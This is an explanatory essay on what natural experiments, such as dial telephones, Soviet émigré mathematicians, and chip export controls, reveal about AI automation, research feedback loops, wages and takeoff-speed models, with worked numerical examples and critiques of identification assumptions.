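At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one at work, and 7 percent used one every day. At the most supportive workplaces, 28 percent used one every day. Because daily use differs by only 21 percentage points, a 2 percent difference in pay between the two groups of workplaces would imply an effect of almost 10 percent on each additional daily user, if daily use is what affects pay. Comparing workplaces could therefore miss a sizable effect, although Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect when they looked at daily users directly.

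Microsoft's engineers had used older versions of Copilot for years before 2026, so the 24 percent gain is what the new agents added to existing AI tools. The gain over having no AI could be larger. Future studies will have even more trouble measuring that gain, because few office workers will be left who have never used AI.

### Firms that had barely reorganized

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how far large American companies had integrated AI, based on their annual reports to regulators. In 2025, 11 percent had built it deeply into their business and another 10 percent used it in production. Two-thirds of the companies in these two categories were technology firms. Companies that used AI more did not have higher revenue per employee.

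This is a correlation, and annual reports are an imperfect guide to what companies do, but it suggests that nearly all the evidence on AI comes from companies at the stage of the Taftville mill, with new motors turning the old shafts. Cryptocurrency trading, where people can start with little more than a computer and some money, may be further along. Wu found that the number of addresses trading on price differences between Ethereum exchanges quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. The 50 most active still made half of those trades, because speed and capital remained scarce after software became cheap.

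Studies of AI are therefore better evidence than historical cases of which workers and tasks AI affects first. Historical cases are better evidence of how long reorganization takes and how much it adds, because factories finished converting to electricity long ago and most companies have only begun converting to AI.

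## Shocks to research: scientists, compute and the production of ideas

Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on how strong this feedback is. That depends on how much faster research goes with more researchers or more compute, the processing power used to train AI models and run experiments.

### The equation for producing ideas

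Growth economists describe research with an equation that Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. λ measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances.

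The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are the percentage by which a permanent 1 percent increase in effort eventually raises the level of the technology.

Suppose better software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. Then I rises in step with A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling of A makes growth 41 percent faster, whereas if β is 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling halves the growth rate.

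Research effort also combines researchers, L, with compute, K. Economists usually combine them with the formula that Epoch AI used for remote and in-person work. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, adding unlimited researchers can at most double research effort if the number of chips stays fixed.

National statistics are weak evidence about these parameters. From 1948 to 2014, American total factor productivity grew 1.41 percent a year while research effort grew 5.15 percent, which implies an r of about 0.27 for the whole economy. But the two series rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had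 no effect on productivity. A shock that changes the number of researchers in some fields or places but not others could provide better evidence.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none. Allied bombing later destroyed some university buildings but not others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) used both events to compare the value of scientists with the value of buildings and equipment.

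When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and did not recover, whereas losing 10 percent of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily.

That doesn't necessarily mean AI research depends much more on researchers than on compute. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital* that universities can easily buy replacements for ordinary laboratory equipment. But few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a developer that loses access to them may have no other supplier.

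The dismissals also don't show how much research the world lost, because the estimate is a relative effect. Many of the scientists emigrated and kept working, so part of Germany's loss was a gain for British and American universities.

Studies of scientists who were expelled or died disagree about how much researchers help each other. Earlier work by Waldinger found that the doctoral students of expelled stars did worse, but the colleagues who stayed were no less productive. Pierre Azoulay and two co-authors found that when a star scientist died, the star's co-authors became less productive. One explanation is that researchers learn more from close collaborators than from others in their department.

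### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the Soviet period, the government kept its mathematicians apart from Western ones, and the two groups specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, including 336 to the United States.

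In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran scored 29,392 American mathematicians on how closely their earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialties. They compared how output changed after 1992 for those with more and less overlap. The Soviet collapse surprised even experts, so American mathematicians probably did not choose their fields with it in mind.

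Going from no overlap to complete overlap reduced a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers by 2008. The average American published 6.8 papers over those years, so the loss was about a third. But few people were near complete overlap. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest score was 0.63, where 1 is complete overlap.

Borjas and Doran also estimated how many papers the established American mathematicians would have published without the émigrés. For 1992 to 1999 they extended each mathematician's earlier career pattern, and for 1992 to 2008 they used their main regression with the effect of overlap removed.

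| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by established Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés in the US | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |

Neither total differs significantly from the prediction, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that Americans didn't write. The longer comparison is too imprecise to settle this, because the émigrés' net contribution could have been anywhere from a loss of about 40 papers a year to a gain of about 610, a range that includes all 432 of the papers they wrote. The shorter comparison does imply that they displaced Americans, but its method predicted badly, since the Americans with the least overlap published 39 percent more than predicted.

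The number of jobs also barely changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time faculty with doctorates in American mathematics departments that granted PhDs rose from 6,008 to 6,147, and the number fell at the highest-ranked departments. Many émigrés therefore took posts that Americans would otherwise have held, so I in the equation hardly rose and we can learn little about λ from the episode. It does show what can happen when the number of talented people rises while something they all need stays fixed. For AI systems doing research, that could be the compute they need to test their ideas.

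Counting papers may also miss some of the benefit, because journals have limited space and better ideas don't necessarily lead to more papers. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

### Wartime research money

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded a huge applied research program. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions it funded and found that the money created clusters of technology firms and inventors around the country and increased high-tech employment, with effects lasting until at least the 1970s. They attribute the persistence partly to the benefits of researchers and firms being close together.

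Unlike the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians, this shock brought money for more posts and equipment. It fits the view that research expands when both people and their tools become more plentiful. But because the money paid for both, we can't tell from this shock how easily one can replace the other. Officials also tended to give contracts to institutions that were already strong, and growing clusters may have drawn inventors from elsewhere, so the national gain could be smaller than the local one. Gross and Sampat warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* about the limits of generalizing from the wartime program.

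### Continents cut off by rising seas

Those three shocks modestly changed the number of researchers or their funding. Kremer (1993) studied a much larger difference. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact among the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small, nearby Flinders Island.

In Kremer's model, each person has some chance of inventing something, and everyone in the region can use the invention. Better technology lets the region feed more people, who invent more. Some forecasters expect the same feedback from AI. Larger regions started with more people, so they should have advanced faster.

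By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania was fourth, and its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. Flinders Island was last, its people having died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions still inhabited would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

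The odds make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they compare Kremer's explanation only with chance. Larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates. Either advantage could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention, and five regions are too few to separate the explanations.

Kremer also checked whether the model could predict population density. He set the rate of invention to match the Old World's density in 1500, then applied that rate to the other regions.

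| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model does reasonably well for Australia and Tasmania, but it predicts about 2 million people in the Americas, where Kremer's source estimates 14 million. Kremer suggests several possible reasons for the gap, including differences in land quality and errors in the starting population.

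The fit is also fragile, because a 1 percent higher rate of invention would make the Old World's population in the model infinite before 1500. Kremer notes that such explosions are a feature of the model, which leaves out the fall in birth rates that comes with higher incomes. The land bridges are therefore evidence that more people can produce more technology, but forecasters can't use them to predict when such feedback would become explosive.

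### Researchers and compute at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ for AI research. They ask what would happen if AI could fully replace human AI researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed. They define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether algorithms improve explosively depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion occurs when r is above 1, which they consider possible, though the evidence is mixed. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has a weight of one half, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

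They collected 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here w is researchers' pay and p is the price of compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company should use more compute per researcher, and the size of the response gives σ.

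In a second version, researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the company's largest models. Those models have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though compute has become cheaper.

The choice between the two can reverse the conclusion. Suppose pay stays the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company uses 100 times as much research compute per employee. The first version then gives a σ of 2, because a tenfold fall in price raised use a hundredfold. Now suppose the company's largest training run also grew 1,000-fold. A full-scale experiment then costs 100 times as much, and the company can run only a tenth as many per employee. The second version gives a σ of 0.5, because a hundredfold rise in price cut use to a tenth.

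Whitfill and Wu's actual estimates are even further apart:

| Data or method | σ, researchers and compute | σ, researchers and large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace large experiments at all. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first version's σ fell below 1, which is enough to change the forecast in their model, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test.

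The second version has a serious data problem. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Because the second version also controls for training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and the regression can explain research compute almost perfectly whatever the true σ is. The result only estimates how headcount moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant, and that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

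Even if σ is low, compute may not be a firm limit, because better algorithms could reduce the compute needed both for experiments and for running AI researchers. If both inputs grew in step with A, research effort would too, whatever the value of σ, and the test for an explosion would again be whether r is above 1. This requires that useful experiments stay the same size. If researchers must always experiment near the scale of the largest models, and companies use every efficiency gain to make those models more powerful, the number of experiments doesn't rise.

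### Why wages and compute prices are not a clean shock

In a natural experiment, compute would become cheaper for some AI companies and not others, for reasons unrelated to their research. But compute became cheaper for all four companies over the same years, so most of the evidence comes from comparing each company with its own past.

Developers also learned during this period that larger models work better, which would have led them to buy more compute per employee even at constant prices. The first version attributes the whole increase in compute per employee to prices, so it probably overstates σ.

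Pay, like compute, is not independent of research. Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers becoming better at using compute. Employers would then pay them more and also give them more chips, which would look like substitution in the regression. To avoid this problem, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, on the grounds that local pay affects a company's mix of inputs only through what it pays its own staff. But an AI boom can raise skilled wages in the cities where AI companies hire, and it also leads those companies to buy more chips.

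### Export controls as an experiment on compute

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just within the limits, and has revised them several times since. The government imposed this shock on Chinese developers but not on American ones. If compute is hard to replace, research at Chinese companies should have slowed relative to research at American companies.

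Nobody knows how much compute the export controls took away. Chinese companies had bought chips before the rules took effect, and DeepSeek's parent company reportedly held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Companies could also buy versions that complied with the rules, rent computers in other countries or obtain smuggled chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules.

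Spillovers also weaken the comparison. Chinese developers can read American papers and train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A Chinese model can therefore match an American one even if its developers did not make the same discoveries. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, which American companies can adopt.

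Stockpiles, smuggling and distillation make compute look less important than it is. A small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence that researchers can make up for missing chips. Other differences could distort the comparison in either direction. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first export controls and changed AI investment in both countries, and the Chinese government has supported its own chipmakers.

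The controls are also a problem for Whitfill and Wu's method, which assumes that a company can buy as much compute as it wants at the market price. One of their four companies is DeepSeek, and a company that can't buy more chips may have little compute per researcher even if it could easily have replaced one with the other.

A comparison within China would be more informative. Some companies and university laboratories had large stocks of chips in October 2022 and others had few, while all had access to the same foreign papers and models. Researchers would need reliable records of who held which chips. They would also have to account for differences in ambition, since the companies that stockpiled were probably already the most ambitious.

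### From a few more scientists to millions of AI researchers

The 336 Soviet émigrés increased the number of active American mathematicians by about 1 percent, but they were so productive that their papers equaled about 6 percent of the expected total. The table shows how much faster research would go, under three sets of assumptions, if a field's compute stayed fixed while its number of researchers grew by 6 percent or a thousandfold.

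| Assumption | 6 percent more researchers | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, compute not needed | 1.06 | 1,000 |
| λ = 0.5, compute not needed | 1.03 | 32 |
| λ = 1, compute has half the weight, σ = 0.5 | 1.03 | 2 |

In the longer of Borjas and Doran's comparisons, the change in total output could have been anywhere from a 1 percent loss to an 8 percent gain. This range is compatible with all three. The last two would be hard to tell apart even with a far more precise study, even though they differ by a factor of 16 once the number of researchers rises a thousandfold.

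AI researchers would also differ from human ones in ways we can't learn from these shocks. The Soviet mathematicians were valuable partly because they had spent decades working on different problems with different methods. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they may tend to pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ. But a company could make every copy as good as its best one, whereas a German department that lost its best physicist could not easily hire someone as good.

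Only Kremer's regions differ by factors this large. The Old World had at least 80,000 times as many people as Tasmania in 1500, but had taken more than 11,000 years to build its lead.

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials to estimate σ. An AI company could give some teams many more AI agents than others while holding each team's compute for experiments fixed. This would remove most of the confounders in the price data, but a trial can only add researchers as capable as existing models.

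## Which assumptions survive the move to full automation

A study of a past shock can mislead a forecaster if it is wrong about its own setting or if its findings don't transfer to full automation. The cash machine story may be wrong about its own setting because it has no comparison group, and better data could fix that. The telephone study is probably right that young women found other jobs, but those jobs still needed people, so better data wouldn't make the finding apply to full automation.

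### How the shocks met the assumptions

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each shock met the identifying assumptions from the first section. The last row is for full automation.

| Shock | Unrelated to other causes | Groups otherwise on parallel paths | Acted through one channel | No spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | Doubtful | No comparison group | Doubtful | No comparison group |
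| Dial telephones | Mostly | Probably | Probably | Mostly |
| Cheap hydropower | Mostly | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Chinese imports | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Call-center closure, 2020 | Yes | Probably | Mostly | Probably |
| Japanese parts, 2011 | Yes | Probably | Mostly | Partly |
| Russian gas, 2022 | Mostly | No comparison group | Doubtful | No comparison group |
| Soviet mathematicians | Yes | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |
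| ChatGPT and young workers | Disputed | Disputed | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Full automation | No | No comparison group | No | No comparison group |

The earthquake and the Soviet collapse were unrelated to conditions in American car plants or mathematics departments. Automation is rarely so independent of local conditions. Firms are much more likely to automate when labor gets more expensive, as the essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* points out. Suppose wages are rising 4 percent a year in one city and 1 percent in another. Firms automate only in the first city, which slows wage growth there to 3 percent. A simple comparison shows wages growing 2 points faster in the automated city, although automation slowed wage growth there by 1 point.

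Parallel trends will also be hard to find, because firms can react to forecasts of AI before they buy any. By the time machines can do everything, no occupation will have been unaffected for long enough to serve as a baseline.

Switching telephone exchanges to dial changed how calls were connected and not much else, whereas full automation would change prices, the pace of research and government budgets together. This difference matters less to a forecaster who wants the total effect of everything that comes with AI than to one who wants the effect on jobs alone. But even an estimate of the total effect applies to AI only if the same changes accompany it. When cotton mills electrified, for example, some power companies lent them money, which probably won't happen with AI.

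Spillovers are the hardest problem. They were small in the telephone study because operators held about 2 percent of young women's jobs, so a city that switched to dial barely affected its neighbors. The small size of the shock is part of why the study is credible, but it also means the study provides little evidence about large shocks.

Laws may keep some good comparisons possible for a while. If one state lets software practice law and a neighboring state does not, for reasons unrelated to the market for lawyers, researchers will have something close to the Easton and Weston comparison. But they will need to account for clients who cross the state line to save money.

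### How well results transfer in general

Economists have tested directly whether results from one setting hold in another, in a few fields where many researchers studied the same thing. Vivalt (2020) used the results of 635 evaluations of development programs, such as school meals, bed nets and small loans. According to the online chapter *Generalisability*, one study's result correctly predicted the direction of a similar study's effect 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Predicting that the effect would be the same size would typically be wrong by about 249 percent.

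Some effects transferred much better than others. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019), slides on an earlier version of the work, lists three cases in which the direction of the effect could be predicted at least 90 percent of the time. Bed nets reduced malaria, payments to families who kept their children in school raised enrollment, and text-message reminders raised attendance. For small loans and lessons in personal finance, predictions were only slightly better than chance. Sampling error explained 9 percent of the variation in results, so most of the differences were real. Government programs had smaller effects than those run by academics and charities.

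Published studies may also overstate the effects they measure. *Generalisability* reports that Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared 126 trials run by two American "nudge units," which test small changes such as reworded letters, with similar trials in academic journals. The published trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4. Selective publication explained about 70 percent of the difference. Journals may also favor striking results about historical shocks.

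Vivalt's numbers can't be used directly as error rates for forecasts about AI. Many development programs have effects close to zero, and the direction of a tiny effect is hard to predict, so forecasts of larger effects could be more accurate. But forecasts about AI could also be less accurate, because a telephone exchange and a language model have far less in common than two school meal programs.

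A closer test uses a natural experiment that occurs everywhere. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and since chance determines the sexes, economists can use this to estimate how another child affects a mother's employment. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015) studied how well the results in some countries predict those in others. *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation* extends their work to 139 censuses, predicting the effect in each from the others. The predictions were reasonably good when they drew on many censuses from places similar to the target, but forecasters of full automation have no earlier cases to draw on.

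Even a pattern that has held many times can disappear when people's expectations change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976 about models that governments used to plan economic policy. In the 1920s, a young woman who lost an entry-level job might have paid for a typing course because she expected offices to need typists for decades. An observer could conclude that people who lose one kind of entry-level job train for another. If she had expected machines to take over typing within three years, she might not have paid for the course, and the pattern would have disappeared even though her abilities and wishes were the same.

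Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on things that stay the same when conditions change, such as what people want and what technology can do. Forecasters often treat the elasticity of substitution, σ, as one of these, but it depends on how much time firms have to adjust.

### Wages can rise until the last task goes

Even if wages rise as machines take over more tasks, they may not keep rising. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) explains why, building on Kremer's theory of work in which one bad step ruins the whole product. The theory is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

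In their model, a worker divides h hours among n tasks, and output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. If the worker produces quality a per hour, output is (ah/n)^n. When machines take over k tasks at quality θ, the worker has more time for the others, and output becomes

θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a consultant has eight hours for four tasks, and output is the product of the tasks' qualities. Two hours on a task gives it a quality of 1, so output is 1. If software takes over two tasks, also at a quality of 1, the consultant can spend four hours on each remaining task. This doubles the quality of those tasks, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the software's quality were only 0.5, output would stay at 1 (0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2).

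Automation can raise pay as long as some tasks still need the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which average over an occupation's tasks, overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another. But once software can do all of a consultant's tasks well enough, the hours it frees have no use in that job.

Employers also gain most from automating the last task. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. The firm saves the worker's whole wage if that is the only task left, but must keep paying it if the worker still has 19 others. The essay therefore argues that truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, are at more risk than management consultants, who score much higher on AI exposure. A reader replied that workers in complex jobs would then become more valuable until they were abruptly displaced.

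The same reversal can happen to a whole economy. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy on its way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can. Output is

Y = A[K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the amount of capital (machines), L is the number of workers, A is general productivity, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is assumed to be below one.

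Labor is scarce, and a worker earns more than a machine, as long as there are more machines per automated task than workers per remaining task. Each newly automated task spreads the machines over more tasks and crowds the workers into fewer. Once the share of automated tasks, Φ, reaches K/(K + L), workers and machines become interchangeable and earn the same. This threshold does not depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

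One of their examples has ten units of capital for each worker and a σ of 0.2. With A set at 1, the formula gives:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100 percent |
| 80 percent | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91 percent |
| 82 percent | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84 percent |
| 85 percent | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63 percent |
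| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14 percent |
| 91 percent or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 percent |

In an example economy with a fixed amount of capital, an economist who studied any period before machines could do 82 percent of tasks would correctly find that automation raised wages. Wages then fall by 85 percent as machines take over the next 9 percent of tasks. In reality, the owners of profitable machines would build more of them, which could delay the fall, but Korinek and Suh prove that wages collapse at full automation however much people save.

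### New jobs may not need people

Full automation would also take over the jobs that absorbed workers after earlier shocks. Technology has created new kinds of work in the past, but Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before the job existed. If machines can do each of these, they can also do any new job made from them.

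*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what people would earn in an economy where AI can in principle do all work, including controlling robots. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottleneck work, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. Restrepo shows that if computing power keeps growing, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

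Wages can't rise above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, but they don't fall to zero, because computing power remains costly. If an AI system could do a translator's work for $2 an hour of computing, no employer would pay the translator much more than that. The cap also applies to jobs that people keep. If a hotel receptionist's pay rose above the cost of automating the desk, the hotel would automate it.

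If computing power kept growing after full automation, labor's share of income would shrink toward zero. Suppose computers need 10^16 operations a second to do one person's work, the low end of the range Restrepo gives for a human brain. Doing the work of all eight billion people would then take about 10^26 operations a second. If the world's computers could do a hundred times that, labor's share of income would be at most about 1 percent.

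Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they would in an economy with no computing, because they could always cut themselves off from AI and produce things the old way. Today's wages already include the benefit of working alongside machines, so the proof doesn't rule out a fall from their current level. In the table above, the final wage of 1.0 equals the wage before any automation but is far below the peak. The proof also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, people who had cut themselves off would have to pay more for them too. Restrepo thinks this effect would be limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of both.

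Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic about how scarce resources affect wages. They simulate an economy that automates only 1 percent of its remaining human tasks a year but pays 10 percent of its income for something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages peak after about 10 years, even though there are always tasks left for people. However, they find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge.

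### Years instead of a generation

AT&T could shrink its staff of operators partly through normal turnover, and in the towns hit by Chinese imports, many of the new jobs went to people who had been children when the shock began. If AI displaced office workers within three years, few of them would have retired by then, and few children would have grown up into different careers.

The speed of automation can also change the direction of its effect on wages. Machines that do some tasks make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but only if owners build enough machines to keep up. In Korinek and Suh's model, the outcome depends on the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. With the values they use in their simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

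| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent a year |
| 5 percent | 10 percent a year |
| 9 percent | 18 percent a year |
| 12 percent | 12 percent a year |
| 15 percent | 6 percent a year |
| 18 percent or more | None, after a fall to what machines earn |

Jones and Tonetti estimate, based on ChatGPT's answers, that the past rate of automation was 1.7 percent a year. At rates like that, faster automation means faster wage growth, so historical data could never reveal that this relationship reverses at 9 percent.

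The turning point is uncertain because it is half the fastest growth that building more machines can sustain. With these values, that limit is 18 percent a year, so the turning point is 9 percent. If the limit were 6 percent, the turning point would be 3 percent, less than twice the past rate.

Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks for people. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make labor scarce again. Someone who studied only the first five years would forecast that wages would never recover. In two other simulations, machines take over every task within 20 years or within 5. In both, wages collapse before full automation and don't recover. The collapse comes after about three years in the faster one.

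### Every sector at once

People who lose their jobs in one industry usually compete for openings in others. Suppose Easton has 100,000 workers, and its employers fill 3,000 vacancies a year. The 100 clerks displaced by software add little to the competition for those jobs. If AI displaced 20,000 office workers in one year, there would be nearly seven of them for every vacancy, and employers would probably offer fewer vacancies because they could use AI too. If every city and country automated at once, workers could not escape by moving, and trade could not make up for shortages.

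Researchers would also lose their comparison groups. They could still compare countries that automate earlier with those that automate later, but the late countries would trade with the early ones, use the same AI models and prepare for automation before it reached them. Researchers would be left with a single history of the whole world and, as in the cash machine story, nothing to compare it with.

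### Can the early stages predict the later ones?

One view is that natural experiments need not predict the effects of full automation, because firms will automate tasks gradually. Researchers will be able to measure each step, and forecasters can update as the evidence arrives. The monthly payroll figures on young workers already let them do this.

How well recent trends predict wages depends on what is holding automation back. Restrepo compares two cases. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worth the cost, so wages change gradually and recent trends are a fair guide to the near future. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages can change suddenly. Once AI can do every task that a group of workers can do, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing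 that replaces them.

Gradual improvement in AI can also lead to sudden changes in how firms use it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. AI can do several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result, which saves time if AI rarely fails.

Suppose a report takes five steps and five hours to produce by hand, and checking an AI attempt takes two hours. If AI succeeds at each step 60 percent of the time, it completes all five steps in 8 percent of attempts, and a person would spend about 26 hours checking to get one good report. At 80 percent per step, checking still takes about 6 hours, so the firm keeps writing its reports by hand. At 85 percent it takes 4.5 hours, and the firm switches to AI, although the larger improvement from 60 to 80 percent had not changed who did the work.

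Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other, and AI does a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps suited to it are scattered. These patterns fit the model, but they come from a single point in time and don't show firms crossing a threshold. The researchers relied on a GPT model for the order of steps in each occupation.

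If thresholds are common, a study that finds no effect on jobs can be right and still predict little about next year. The Danish finding on chatbots might be an example, though the same result would appear if chatbots didn't matter much. Labor's share of income may give an earlier warning than wages. In Korinek and Suh's example, it has already fallen to 91 percent while wages are still rising. But it then falls from 91 to 14 percent as machines take over just another 10 percent of tasks. If they take over 2 percent of tasks a year, forecasters have five years to notice.

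### Findings that should transfer best

The assumption most likely to survive full automation is that experienced workers who lose their jobs are harmed. Telephone operators in the 1920s and factory workers after 2000 lived in very different economies, but both groups were more likely to end up in lower-paid work or out of work, because skills that suited one job were worth less elsewhere. This harm occurs whether or not the rest of the economy is doing well. It should be larger if other occupations are shrinking too, so past cases are more likely to understate it than to exaggerate it.

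The size and timing of the losses are much less certain. American firms have so far responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by laying off experienced staff. Governments could also replace lost income more generously than they did for factory workers.

Old firms reorganize slowly, and this should hold in the early stages of automation, when people still have to redesign the work. Supply shortages show that output falls when firms suddenly run short of something they can't replace. This would hold even with no human workers, since machines need energy and materials. But past cases don't show which input will be scarce, because that can change, as it did when Britain escaped the limits of land.

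The recovery of total employment is the least likely to transfer, because it depended on work that no machine could do.

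## What this means for takeoff-speed models

The evidence that displaced workers lose out and old firms reorganize slowly is not enough to forecast takeoff speed, which also depends on how much computing full automation would take, how quickly research would speed up, and how far bottlenecks would hold back output. Several models combine these inputs, including one that Tom Davidson built in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, and GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its own model every few months.

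### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's model tracks effective compute, which is the number of calculations used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute.

In the model, companies spend money on chips and research, and research improves hardware and algorithms, with diminishing returns. As the largest training runs grow, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks. Some of those tasks are part of hardware and software research, so automating them speeds up further advances.

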